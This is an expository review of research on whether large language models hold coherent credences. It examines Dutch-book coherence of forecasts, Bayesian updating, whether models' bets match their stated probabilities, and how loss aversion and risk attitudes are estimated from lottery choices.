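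The models differed much less in accuracy. Their Brier scores ran from 0.197 to 0.216, a narrow range for a task in which even a forecaster who knew the true frequencies would often be surprised. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some of this correlation is mathematical, because moving an incoherent set of forecasts to the nearest coherent set reduces the total squared error whatever happens. But the reduction is tiny when the incoherence is small, about 0.00012 per forecast in the worked example, so it explains little of the difference in accuracy among the top models. Several of the models may also have been trained on the later stock prices, which would improve their accuracy without necessarily making them coherent.

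### What makes the forecasts more or less coherent

The incoherence in GPT-OSS-120B comes mostly from mismatches between its answers to logically related questions, with little due to random variation between runs. When Andrews and Sarkar asked it the same question five times, 95 percent of the answers were identical across all five runs, and averaging the runs before computing the bookmaker's profit reduced it only modestly.

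A bookmaker could profit more when the questions link events. When the prompt covered two stocks, adding the 16 events of the form "A lands in this range and B in that one" raised the profit by 0.0024. Adding events can never lower this profit, so the paper also compares sets of eight events each. In the linked sets, four joint events added up to one of the single-stock events. In the other sets, the joint events were scattered, so the probabilities had one fewer equation to satisfy. The profit from the linked sets was 0.0010 higher across stocks and 0.0021 higher across days.

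The effects of changing the prompt fit the miscounting explanation. Supplying the number of past returns in each range lowered the bookmaker's profit. Telling the model to count them itself and then apply judgment raised the profit considerably, perhaps because the model could miscount and adjust differently in each of the 14 separate sessions. Adding a news headline about the company also raised it a lot. The profit almost disappeared when the model gave all 14 probabilities in response to a single query.

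Miscounting can't explain the effect of irrelevant remarks. Andrews and Sarkar added a short note from the person requesting the forecast, who mentioned having had coffee, a phone battery at 70 percent, or a gut feeling that the probability was around 70 percent. Most of the notes increased incoherence. The gut feeling and a note expressing optimism had the largest effects, and irrelevant details could raise the profit tenfold. The same note accompanied the questions about an event and its opposite, so if it pulled both answers toward 70 percent, they would add up to more than 100 percent. This is a bigger problem for the view that models have credences than a counting error would be, because it suggests that the number depends partly on things that have no bearing on the claim, although people's estimates also drift toward irrelevant numbers.

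### Coherence on ordinary forecasting questions

Stock returns are an unusual subject because counting past days won't answer most questions about the future. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, had already found that models' probability judgments broke the rules of probability in ways similar to people's. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, applied ten rules to questions from prediction platforms and news articles. One rule requires the probabilities of an event and its negation to sum to 1, another requires two phrasings of a question to get the same answer, and a third requires P(A) × P(B given A) to equal P(A and B).

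They allowed for some noise, since an election model can still be useful if it gives a candidate 48 percent on one run and 50 percent on the next. They counted a failure only when the conflict was at least as bad as giving an event 50 percent and its negation 60 percent. Even so, o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, failed the negation check on 58 percent of the platform questions and the paraphrase check on 56 percent.

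A forecaster can pass some of these checks without knowing anything. Paleka and colleagues point out that always answering "50 percent" satisfies the negation and paraphrase rules. By the same reasoning, it satisfies seven of the ten rules, failing only the two about conditional probabilities and the one that splits "A or B" into "A" and "B but not A". On the news questions, those three checks also tracked accuracy best. Violations of them, by the study's betting-based measure, correlated with the Brier score at 0.63 to 0.75, compared with −0.36 for negation. The comparison included so few forecasters that the exact numbers are shaky, but it makes sense that a rule is a poor test of what a forecaster knows if vague answers can satisfy it.

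Paleka and colleagues also tried to repair the incoherence. Their program asked GPT-4o-mini several related questions, found the bets that would exploit its answers, and adjusted the answers until the profit shrank. The forecasts became more coherent on the rules used for the repair, but did not reliably become more coherent on the other rules or more accurate. This suggests that adjusting a model's answers can make them more coherent without improving its representation of the world.

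In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked three models the same questions in separate chats and within one chat. The questions covered 30 scenarios, ten for each of three rules: the probabilities of an event and its complement sum to 1, two descriptions of the same event get the same probability, and a narrower event is no more likely than a broader one that contains it. In separate chats, more than half of the scenarios allowed a Dutch book for nearly every combination of model and rule. Within one chat, the rate fell to 10 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one of the 30 scenarios for Gemma 4 31B.

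They conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but lack a persistent representation shared between conversations. The first claim is well supported. The second is less secure because they count any deviation as a failure, even 0.60 for an event and 0.41 for its complement. A person asked the same two questions a month apart would probably fail too. Good performance within one chat doesn't establish a common state behind the answers either, since a model that has already written 0.6 can get 0.4 by subtraction. This is the same copying problem as before, except that the stated number guides another number instead of a bet.

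### Changing a probability when evidence arrives

Coherence also constrains how probabilities should change. Suppose a model assigns 50 percent to each of two rival hypotheses, and gives a certain test result a probability of 80 percent under the first and 20 percent under the second. After it receives that result, it should assign the first hypothesis 80 percent, by Bayes' theorem. If it assigns 65 percent, its answer conflicts with its earlier numbers.

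In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) measure this conflict, which they call the *information processing gap*. According to Filbry and colleagues, the model states its initial probabilities for four hypotheses and the likelihood of the evidence under each, and the researchers compare its updated probabilities with what those numbers imply. The updates were nearly Bayesian when the models took in evidence in some ways, but in others the models seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb.

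Surprisingly, Chen and colleagues found that the rule of thumb often led to better performance on later tasks than the exact calculation. They take this to mean that the models' probabilistic beliefs about the world are wrong. An exact calculation carries any errors in the initial probabilities and likelihoods through to the answer, whereas a rule of thumb may avoid some of them. Another possible explanation is that the models' final answers draw on information that their stated likelihoods leave out. In that case, the likelihoods are a poor measure of what the models believe, and forcing the final answers to agree with them would make those answers worse.

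Reasoning removes most of the gap when the problem supplies the numbers. Filbry and colleagues gave Gemma 4 31B an invented protein to classify, with all the necessary distributions in the prompt. The correct probability for the leading candidate was 96.7 percent. The model answered 64.3 percent without reasoning and 96.7 percent with it. But a right answer here mainly shows that the model can do the calculation, as with the easy tables that Sun and colleagues used.

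### Prices at which nobody trades

None of these studies offers the model a bet. They use the bookmaker only to score the model's reports, and he would profit only if the model would buy and sell bets at the probabilities it states. A model that says 60 percent and 50 percent about an election might refuse one of the two bets. It might also have a stable credence but translate it poorly into numbers, in which case its bets would be coherent even though its reports aren't. Andrews and Sarkar treat coherence as a property of the responses, which may not correspond to anything the model believes.

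Simon Goldstein's view that each conversation is its own agent gives another reason for caution. If he is right, a Dutch book assembled across conversations resembles a profit made by trading between two people who disagree, each of whom may be perfectly coherent. But his view also weakens the case for expecting a probability stated in one conversation to match a choice made in another, and many tests of whether models act on their probabilities depend on that expectation.

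Like framing effects, incoherence doesn't rule out belief, since people show it too. Yamin and colleagues, who run a related check on medical cases, allow that a decision maker may sincerely hold slightly incoherent probabilities. Coherent probabilities can also be inaccurate. In an example from Andrews and Sarkar, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent gives a bookmaker no way to guarantee a profit.

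The size of the incoherence matters more than whether there is any. With GPT-OSS-120B on the basic questions, a typical set of forecasts needs to move by only about 0.2 percentage points to become coherent, which would rarely change a decision. With Mistral Small 3.2, some forecasts have to move by about 20 points, enough to turn many acceptable bets into bad ones. Even if Mistral always acted on its stated probabilities, an observer who knew its probability for one event would have little idea how it would bet on a closely related one.

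## Bets offered at stated odds

Researchers have to offer a model bets to learn whether it would act on the probabilities it states. In *Can Language Representation Models Think in Bets?*, Tang and Kejriwal (2022) offered bets to BERT and three similar models. These models predate ChatGPT and answer multiple-choice questions by scoring the options. The bets depended on chance events such as coin tosses, and the models had to pick the option with the higher expected gain. They did this only after training on bets with the same structure. When the form of the bet changed, their performance fell by more than 25 percent on average but stayed well above chance.

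A coin toss has a known probability, so these bets tested only whether a model could use a known probability. Testing for credences requires events whose probability the model must judge for itself. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) used 366 questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events. One asked whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. Each question had at least 100 forecasters and opened after January 1, 2025, the latest training cutoff of the seven models in the study. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three smaller open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small.

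Pal and colleagues measured each model's belief by its token probabilities for T and F and by the probability it stated after analyzing the question. In a separate prompt, they gave the model $100, told it the probability implied by the market, which served as the price, and asked how much it would bet and on which side.

### The best bet at a given price

The right bet depends on what the bettor wants, so Pal and colleagues told the models which utility function to maximize. Under linear utility, every dollar is worth the same. Under logarithmic utility, the value of money is its logarithm, so doubling one's money is worth the same to a rich bettor as to a poor one.

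As a warm-up, they offered a bet on a fair coin. A ticket that paid $1 for heads cost $0.25, so a stake of x dollars on heads would win 3x or lose x. The expected profit is

0.5 × 3x − 0.5 × x = x

and each extra dollar staked adds a dollar to it. A bettor with linear utility should therefore stake all $100, even though this leaves her with nothing half the time. A bettor with logarithmic utility maximizes

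0.5 ln(100 + 3x) + 0.5 ln(100 − x)

Setting the derivative to zero gives 3/(100 + 3x) = 1/(100 − x), so x = 33.3. She stakes a third of her money and ends up with either $200 or about $67.

More generally, let p be the bettor's credence in Yes and q the price. With linear utility, she should put everything on Yes if p is above q and everything on No if p is below q. With logarithmic utility, she should stake the fraction

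(p − q)/(1 − q) on Yes if p > q, or (q − p)/q on No if p < q

If a model sizes its bets by the Kelly criterion, the experimenter can infer its credence from the size of its stake. For example, staking a third of its money on Yes at a price of 0.25 implies a credence of 0.25 + 0.75/3, or 0.5. Under linear utility, by contrast, credences of 0.26 and 0.99 lead to the same bet at that price.

### How the seven models bet

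Most of the models bet correctly on the coin but did much worse on the Metaculus questions. Pal and colleagues worked out the best bet for each probability they had elicited and measured how far the actual bet was from it in dollars. Under logarithmic utility, most models were further from their own best bets, on average, than they would have been if they had never bet or had treated every question as 50-50. A bet can be further from the best bet than a stake of zero only if it is on the wrong side or more than twice the right size, so excessive caution can't explain the result.

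Models often chose the wrong side. Under every utility function and measure of belief that Pal and colleagues used, each model bet in the direction its own probability implied at most 79 percent of the time. Random choices would give about 50 percent. Pal and colleagues report that the GPT models chose the wrong side in most cases.

Pal and colleagues report a correlation of around 85 to 90 percent between the sides a model chose under the two utility functions. They conclude that the models' actions are consistent with each other but not with the models' elicited beliefs.

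This stability makes it unlikely that random variation between conversations caused most of the mismatches. Suppose a model forms a new estimate in each conversation, with a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and always bets correctly on that estimate at a price of 0.45. The estimate falls below the price 69 percent of the time, so the side implied by a probability from one conversation would match the side chosen in another only 57 percent of the time (0.69² + 0.31²). But the model's bets under the two utility functions would also match each other only 57 percent of the time, much less than Pal and colleagues found. Something more stable was guiding the bets, perhaps an estimate that the elicited probabilities failed to capture, or just a habit, such as a preference for betting Yes.

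### Backing the likelier outcome

The definition of a mismatch matters here. Pal and colleagues count a bet as consistent if it takes the side on which the market offers better odds than the model's own probability would justify. Suppose a model states 20 percent for an event priced at 10 percent. It expects the event not to happen, but a ticket it values at 20 cents costs only 10, so it should bet Yes. (In a caption, they describe the mismatches as bets "against the side in which they believe", which a reader could easily take to mean the less likely side.)

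A model that always bet on the likelier outcome would bet No in this case and fail the test, even though its bet depended on its belief. It would fail whenever its probability lay between the price and one half. If its probabilities were usually less extreme than the crowd's, it would fail most of the time, which might be how the GPT models did worse than chance. The coin toss can't reveal this mistake because neither side of a fair coin is likelier. Researchers could look for it in the existing data by checking whether the mismatches cluster on questions where the stated probability lies between the price and one half.

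### When T means only "probably not F"

The token probabilities can also overstate a model's confidence, because a model that must answer T or F may put nearly all its probability on the answer it finds likelier, even if it is far from certain. An earlier paper, *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues, 2024; first titled *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?*), shows how large this effect can be. It compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions about probability with the token probabilities they gave when completing a story about the same event. One question asked for the probability that two dice add up to 7. In the matching story, someone had thrown two dice, and the model had to continue the sentence "The sum of their faces is equal to". If the token probabilities matched the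 true ones, "7" would get one sixth.

The models answered the multiple-choice questions well, but their token probabilities often differed greatly from the true ones and shifted with irrelevant events earlier in the story. Mondal and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B the rates of burnout, anxiety and depression among hospital workers on surgical wards and elsewhere. When they asked for the probability that a worker named Sam had anxiety, the correct option was 11 percent, and the model assigned that option a probability of 99.96 percent. But in an open-ended reply about Sam, it first named anxiety as the most common condition, then calculated 14.56 percent for burnout and 10.54 percent for anxiety.

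A token probability of 1 for "heads" doesn't show that a model would bet everything on heads, or that its multiple-choice answers are just something it has learned to recite. Completing a story requires picking a word, and someone who finishes the sentence "the coin landed on" with "heads" isn't certain that it did. According to *Certain but not Probable?* (2025), both GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat gave "heads" a probability of 1.0 when they had to answer with only the result of a coin flip. In the sample dialogues, where they could reason about the probabilities, both models got them right.

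Suppose a model has a credence of 0.2 in an event but gives T a probability of 0.01. At a price of 0.10, it correctly bets Yes, but a researcher who takes 0.01 as its belief will record a bet on the wrong side. This false mismatch occurs whenever the credence lies between the price and one half. If credences and prices were independent and spread evenly from 0 to 1, a model that always bet correctly on its credences would make bets that matched its token probabilities on only 75 percent of questions. If its credences were usually less extreme than the prices, its bets would match on fewer than half.

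The calibration figures suggest that Pal and colleagues did face this problem. The gap between confidence and frequency averaged 0.428 for token probabilities and 0.127 for stated probabilities, each over the experiments that used that measure. The models also had room to reason before betting but not before giving T or F.

The comparison with stated probabilities is stronger evidence, though, because saturated tokens can't explain its mismatches. The 79 percent ceiling applies to this comparison too, and most models' bets were also worse than both baselines when Pal and colleagues used stated probabilities.

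### Seeing the price first

The models stated their probabilities without seeing the market price but saw the price before they bet. A sensible forecaster might change her mind on seeing it, especially about events after her training cutoff, since the crowd may know about recent news. Suppose she moves a share w of the way from her own probability p toward the price q. Her new probability is (1 − w)p + wq, and its distance from the price is

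(1 − w)p + wq − q = (1 − w)(p − q)

which has the same sign as p − q unless w is 1. With p = 0.7 and q = 0.4, a move halfway to the price gives 0.55, and her best bet under logarithmic utility falls from $50 on Yes to $25 on Yes. Under linear utility, it stays at $100. Moving part of the way toward the price can therefore make a bet smaller but can't reverse it.

A model that moved all the way to the market price, adopting it as its own probability, would expect no profit from either side. The prompt required a bet anyway, so we could learn nothing from which side it chose. The wording of the prompt matters here, and Pal and colleagues describe it in two ways. In the first version of their paper, they say they stressed to the models that the market was fair and arbitrage-free, which is a reason to adopt the price. In the prompt they print in a later version, they call the market inefficient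 and say it may not reflect the true odds. A model could also overshoot the price. If it had put an event at 5 percent and then saw a price of 45 percent, it might infer that something important had happened and settle on 60 percent.

The examples in the prompts may also have influenced the bets. The Metaculus prompt contains one worked example, in which the bettor's probability is 10 points above the price and the right bet is $18.3 on Yes. A model that imitated it would lean toward Yes on every question. In the coin-toss prompt, one example has a credence of 0.15 and a price of 0.25. The bet given is $13.3 on No, but the Kelly fraction is (0.25 − 0.15)/0.25 = 0.4, or $40. Only the size of the bet is wrong, but the error may have made it harder for the models to learn the rule for betting No.

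A simple check would be to show the models the price and ask for a probability without offering a bet. If these probabilities predicted the bets, the models would be acting on beliefs that had changed after they saw the price. The original replies may also contain probability estimates, because the prompt told the models to form their own before choosing a stake. Comparing each estimate with the bet in the same reply would show whether the model went wrong in estimating the probability or in choosing the bet.

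Pal and colleagues call the mismatch the *action-belief gap*, and report related problems when models decide whether to look up an answer or keep one that a user has challenged. They suspect two causes. The measures may miss the confidence on which the model acts, and the model may have no fixed confidence at all. They found that a measure's calibration was a poor guide to how well it predicts actions, so they propose judging measures partly by how well they predict actions. The stability of the bets fits the first cause better than the second. If a model had no fixed confidence, its choice of side should have changed more between the two utility functions, unless a habit kept it the same.

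### Wagers in an invented currency

The pilot study in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* offered even odds on every question, which avoided the complications of a market price. Three models, Grok 4, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max, predicted whether each of six other models would correctly answer each of 100 math questions. In the control condition, they only made predictions. In the betting condition, they started with 1,000,000 LLMCoin, an invented currency, and staked between 1 and 100,000 coins on each prediction. Each condition had nine runs of 600 predictions, or 5,400 in total.

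Accuracy was 81.5 percent with wagers and 79.1 percent without them. With only nine runs per condition, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.089). The size of the wager was more informative than this difference.

| Stake in coins | Number of bets | Correct (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 73.9 |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0 |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1 |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 98.8 |

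A model's stakes in each round of 150 predictions could not exceed its total funds, which in the first round covered only ten stakes of the maximum 100,000 coins. To maximize its average winnings, it should have staked the maximum on its ten or so surest predictions and almost nothing on the others. With unlimited funds, it should have staked the maximum on every favorable bet. A small stake therefore doesn't mean that the model's credence was close to 50 percent, and predictions with the smallest stakes were right 74 percent of the time.

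The table probably exaggerates how well stakes track confidence within a round. After each round, the models learned which predictions had been right, and with wagers their accuracy rose from 75.3 percent in the first round to 87.2 percent in the fourth. Their funds also grew, from 1 million coins at the start to an average of 4.3 million before the last round, so they could afford larger stakes as their predictions improved. Still, the largest bets were right more often than the average prediction in any round, so stakes probably reflected confidence to some extent.

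The predictions also required little knowledge of the individual questions. Four of the six answering models got at least 90 of the 100 questions right, and the other two got 22 and 38. A forecaster who always said "correct" for the four strong models and "incorrect" for the two weak ones would have been right 86.2 percent of the time, close to the accuracy in the final round. The predicting models may have learned mainly which two to bet against. Since they stated no probabilities, the study can't show whether their stakes matched the probabilities they would have stated.

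### Bets by newer models

The seven models that Pal and colleagues tested all predate late 2025, and newer ones may bet more consistently. Smolin and Wilder, for example, found that rewording a decision had little effect on the thresholds of the strongest models they tested. There is less evidence from bets on real events. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) had 2026 versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok forecast the tournament's 104 matches and stake up to $100 of play money on each at a bookmaker's odds. The correlation between a model's stake and its confidence in the outcome it backed was 0.85 for Grok, 0.54 for Gemini, 0.53 for ChatGPT and −0.20 for Claude.

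Claude's negative correlation may not mean that its bets conflicted with its beliefs. Under the Kelly criterion, a bettor should stake 12.5 percent of her money on an outcome she considers 30 percent likely if its price is 20 percent, but less than 5 percent on one she considers 80 percent likely if its price is 79 percent. A bettor who thinks the market undervalues outsiders should therefore stake more on outcomes she considers less likely. In the study, Claude did stake more on bets of this kind. It bet against the market 58 percent of the time and was the only one of the four to lose money overall. This suggests that its probabilities were worse than the market's, but doesn't show that it ignored them when betting.

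Grok's high correlation is also hard to interpret. The study describes Grok's staking as similar to the Kelly criterion. Under that criterion, stakes should rise somewhat with confidence, because it recommends a larger stake on a favorite than on an outsider when the edge, the gap between the bettor's probability and the market's, is the same. But stakes should also rise with the edge, and Grok's stakes correlated with its edge at only 0.13. Gemini staked $84 on average, which would be reckless under logarithmic utility but close to optimal under linear utility if it expected a profit on most bets. Deciding whether any of these models acted on its probabilities would require comparing each stake with the best stake under a known utility function.

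*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) provides clearer evidence of mismatches. In games with hidden information, models often failed to choose the action with the highest payoff given their reported beliefs, partly because they tended to choose actions labeled with particular letters. The same habit could also make bets consistent with each other but not with beliefs, and researchers can detect it by swapping the labels. Inserting beliefs recovered from the models' internal activity into the prompt didn't consistently improve their play, which suggests that they also had trouble turning a belief into a good move.

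In a simulated stock market, by contrast, *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that models' forecasts of returns strongly predicted their trades, whereas human investors' stated beliefs tend to predict their trades only weakly. But each model wrote its forecast before trading and still had it in context, which the paper gives as the reason for the strong link. Copying could therefore explain the agreement. That explanation doesn't apply to Pal and colleagues' experiment, because they elicited probabilities and bets separately.

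### Acting on a false belief

A model can also act in line with a probability that is badly wrong. In *Confident at the moment of action*, Joshi (2026) designed a version of chess in which a player wins by capturing the opponent's "Regent", a royal piece whose identity is hidden. From their fourth turn on, players can secretly transfer royal status to another piece. On each turn, the model chose a move and, in the same response, gave probabilities for which opposing piece was the Regent. The software logged every transfer, so Joshi could check the probabilities after the game.

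In 80 games, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 62 pieces that it had given a probability of at least 0.5 of being the Regent, and only one was. A well-calibrated player would have been right at least 31 times on average. Once the rules no longer settled which piece was the Regent, Joshi found no method that reliably beat spreading the probability evenly over all the opponent's pieces. Even a tracker he built by hand, with full access to the game's internal state, failed to do so reliably, so the model had no good basis for its confidence.

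The 62 captures nevertheless agree with the model's stated beliefs. A player who thinks a piece is probably the Regent has good reason to capture it, and the model did so. Its probabilities were wrong, but it acted on them. Joshi also distinguishes whether a belief is accurate from whether it is acted on. On the functional reading of credence, a success rate of 1 in 62 is no evidence that the model lacks credences.

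Joshi separately examined the link between belief and action, using 91 captures on turns when the model had named at least two possible Regents. In 24 cases, or 26.4 percent, the captured piece was one the model had named, about the rate expected if the captures were unrelated to the list. This looks more like a gap between belief and action, but a capture can gain material or remove a threat whether or not the piece is royal. Unlike a bet on the Regent's identity, it therefore has no fixed decision threshold. In one game, the model gave one piece a 70 percent chance of being the Regent and another 20 percent, then captured a third for ordinary tactical reasons. The third piece turned out to be the Regent, and the model won.

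## Risk attitudes in lotteries and the confusion of belief with preference

A capture in chess has no fixed decision threshold, and a simple bet doesn't have one either until we know how the chooser values the payoffs. Take again the model that puts an event at 60 percent and refuses a bet that wins 2 points or loses 1. Suppose it values every point equally, except that a point lost matters λ times as much as a point won. With a credence of p, it should refuse when

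2p < λ(1 − p), or equivalently p < λ/(λ + 2)

A λ of 2 raises this threshold from 33 to 50 percent, and only a λ above 3 raises it past the stated 60.

Varying the odds of the bet doesn't separate credence from loss aversion. Someone who stands to win r or lose 1 should start accepting when r passes λ(1 − p)/p, where p is their credence that they will win and λ is how heavily they weigh losses relative to gains. That switch point is 2 both for a chooser with a credence of one third and no loss aversion and for one with a credence of 0.6 who weighs losses three times as heavily as gains. The two would make the same choice at every value of r, so no amount of such data could distinguish them, which economists call an identification problem.

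Other attitudes to risk explain less. Under logarithmic utility, someone with a credence of 0.6 would refuse the 2:1 bet only if the point at risk were at least about three quarters of everything she had. Risk aversion, however strong, would not lead a bettor to back the side she considers overpriced, but the models that Pal and colleagues tested often did so.

### Lotteries with stated chances

Researchers can separate preference from belief by stating the probabilities in the prompt. If a bet offers a 50 percent chance of winning £10 and a 50 percent chance of losing £6, a model can evaluate it without estimating how likely each outcome is. Its choices then reflect its preferences, as long as it uses the probabilities as stated.

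To turn choices into a measure of risk attitude, researchers assume a formula for utility. One common choice is *constant relative risk aversion*:

u(x) = x^(1 − c)/(1 − c), or ln x when c = 1

Here x is an amount of money, and a higher c means more aversion to risk. When c is 0, each extra pound is worth the same. When c is 0.5, a 50 percent chance of £10 is worth the same as a certain £2.50. Doubling all the amounts also doubles the certain sum, which is why the risk aversion is called "constant relative".

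*Prospect theory*, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979, treats gains and losses differently. Its value function measures outcomes from a reference point, usually the chooser's current position:

v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for losses

An α below 1 means that each additional pound matters less than the last, and a λ above 1 means loss aversion. The theory also replaces each probability p with a decision weight:

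w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

When γ is below 1, small chances count for too much and large ones for too little. With γ = 0.685, an estimate for people, a 10 percent chance has a weight of 0.17 and a 90 percent chance a weight of 0.77. The value of a lottery that mixes a gain and a loss is the weighted sum of the values of the two outcomes.

Researchers then fit the parameters by applying the logit formula to the difference in value between the gamble and the sure option, with μ as the sensitivity of choice to that difference. Suppose α and μ are both 1 and the gamble is the one above, with even chances of winning £10 or losing £6. If λ is 1.5, the gamble is worth 5 − 4.5 = 0.5, and the formula gives a 62 percent chance that the model accepts it. If λ is 2, the gamble is worth 5 − 6 = −1, and the chance falls to 27 percent. If the model accepts in six runs out of ten, a λ of 1.5 therefore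 fits its choices better than a λ of 2. Researchers use a computer to make this comparison across all the choices and search for the parameters that make the observed choices most likely.

Measuring loss aversion, λ, requires lotteries that could end in either a gain or a loss. If all the outcomes are gains, λ doesn't enter the calculation. If all of them are losses, λ multiplies the value of both options, so the data can't distinguish a high λ from a high μ.

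### How much models dislike losses

In June 2026, Marks and Vollberg (2026, *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*) offered nine models choices between a sure amount and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. The gambles used amounts between £0.20 and £12. They ran each model as 30 simulated participants, who each made 90 choices, a third of them involving both a possible gain and a possible loss. Their estimates of the loss-aversion coefficient λ ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, below the human benchmarks they cite, which are 2.25 in a classic study and 1.96 in a recent meta-analysis.

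Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, mostly chose the option with the higher expected value. They took the gamble at least 94 percent of the time when it was worth more than the sure amount and at most 10 percent of the time when it was worth less. GPT-4o mini gambled more than half the time even when the sure amount was worth more. Llama 4 Maverick rarely gambled, whichever option was worth more, and no formula fitted its choices well.

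If these estimates carried over to bets on events, loss aversion could not justify refusing the 2:1 bet at a credence of 60 percent. With a λ of 1.59 and otherwise linear utility, refusing the bet implies a credence below 44 percent. Adding curvature to the utility function would hardly change this conclusion, since α would have to be below about 0.08 to make refusal at 60 percent reasonable.

Asking a model how it would feel about a loss can't replace observing its choices. When the models rated outcomes one at a time, eight of the nine had a larger fitted scale for gains than for losses, the reverse of loss aversion. This asymmetry largely disappeared in their choices, and formulas built from the ratings didn't reliably predict those choices better than formulas built from the amounts of money.

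Wang and colleagues had found less tidy results before they replaced percentages with phrases such as "likely". They used 35 pairs of lotteries that economists had designed to measure all three parameters in people. The table gives the estimates for lotteries with chances stated as numbers, rounded to two decimals. The mean error is the average gap between the predicted and actual share of runs in which the model chose a given option. R² measures improvement over random guessing, where 0 means no improvement.

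| Chooser | α | λ | γ | Mean error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.67 | 2.63 | 0.69 | | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.43 | 0.01 | 3.65 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.50 | 1.91 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.60 | 1.21 | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.45 | 4.00 | 2.89 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
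| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Wang and colleagues trust a fit only if the mean error is at most 0.20 and R² is at least 0.10, which excludes Llama and the 14B version of Qwen. Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-5 mini pass, but their λ estimates of 0.01 and 4 appear to be the limits of the search, so the best-fitting values probably lie outside that range. For the remaining models, λ runs from 0.57 to 1.50, close to the range that Marks and Vollberg found.

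The extreme value for GPT-5 mini is hard to reconcile with the λ of 1.005 to 1.04 that Marks and Vollberg found for the smaller GPT-5 nano, but the two studies used different prompts as well as different models. Wang and colleagues let GPT-5 mini reason but told it not to calculate expected values, and they made the open models answer without reasoning. Marks and Vollberg did not forbid the calculation. A model that can calculate expected values will often choose as if it had no attitude to risk, and forbidding the calculation may reveal an attitude or simply produce worse choices.

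λ is also hard to estimate precisely when a model follows expected value almost perfectly. If the model accepts every gamble that is favorable on average and refuses every unfavorable one, many values of λ near 1 predict the same choices. Marks and Vollberg had this problem in a stock-buying version of the task, where they could interpret λ in only one of six conditions.

### Risk aversion without losses

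In Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, all twelve models were risk averse. The choice was between two portfolios, each described by an expected return m and a standard deviation s, and the model had to answer with a single letter. They assumed that the value of a portfolio is

m − β(m² + s²)

where a positive β means risk aversion. For the open models, they read the strength of preference directly from the scores the model gives to the tokens A and B. For the others, they estimated it from repeated choices.

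The estimates of β ran from 0.003 for Qwen3 8B to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B. This difference can change which portfolio a model prefers. If one portfolio returns 5 percent with a standard deviation of 10 and another returns 10 percent with a standard deviation of 30, the riskier one is better for any chooser with a β below about 0.006. Qwen would usually choose the riskier portfolio, and Ministral would usually choose the safer one.

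This needn't conflict with the near-neutral choices that Marks and Vollberg saw. A model that answers with a single letter can't work through a calculation first, and a standard deviation doesn't show how likely a loss is. Models were also trained on much financial advice that recommends accepting lower returns for less risk. They may be applying that advice to portfolios without being risk-averse elsewhere.

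Buchanan and Foster also found preferences that have nothing to do with risk. When both options were the same portfolio, Gemma 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 put nearly all their probability on one label. Buchanan and Foster canceled this effect by presenting each pair in both orders. If a study always lists the gamble first, researchers could easily misread a preference for the letter A as a taste for risk. Adding a third portfolio worse than both others also changed the odds between those two in every model. The ranking of portfolios was otherwise fairly stable, but the strength of preference wasn't.

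### Whether the formulas fit

Before interpreting a risk parameter, researchers need to know whether the formula containing it predicts the model's choices. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, criticize earlier work for neglecting this. They fitted many utility functions to the lottery choices of six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then tested the best one on choices they hadn't used for fitting. It predicted 94 percent of the choices of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct but only 60 percent of those of a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, not much better than a coin toss. Prospect theory wasn't the best-fitting family for any of the six, although some version of it was best for eight of the nine models that Marks and Vollberg tested.

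Three of the studies tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Wang and colleagues found that prospect theory described its choices badly. Wang, Li and Chen predicted its choices well with a different formula, and Buchanan and Foster found an orderly aversion to risk, with an R² of 0.89 for its token scores. Since the model was the same, the different results must come from the tasks or the fitting.

The fitting method is a plausible explanation. Wang and colleagues fixed the sensitivity μ at 1, while the other two studies estimated it from the data. With μ fixed and prizes from $1 to $1,700, α has to describe both how the model values money and how consistently it chooses. A low α shrinks the differences in value between lotteries, so a model that chooses erratically may get a low α and look risk averse. This may also be why Wang and colleagues' estimates of α are so similar across models.

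### Stories that change the choice

*An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) makes the strongest claim that models follow prospect theory. Payne gave five models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, short stories with three options each. The safe option secured 0.5 points for certain, the middle one had a 50 percent chance of 1 point, and the riskiest had a 25 percent chance of 2 points. All three were worth 0.5 points on average. One version of each story described the points as gains, and the other described them as losses to prevent.

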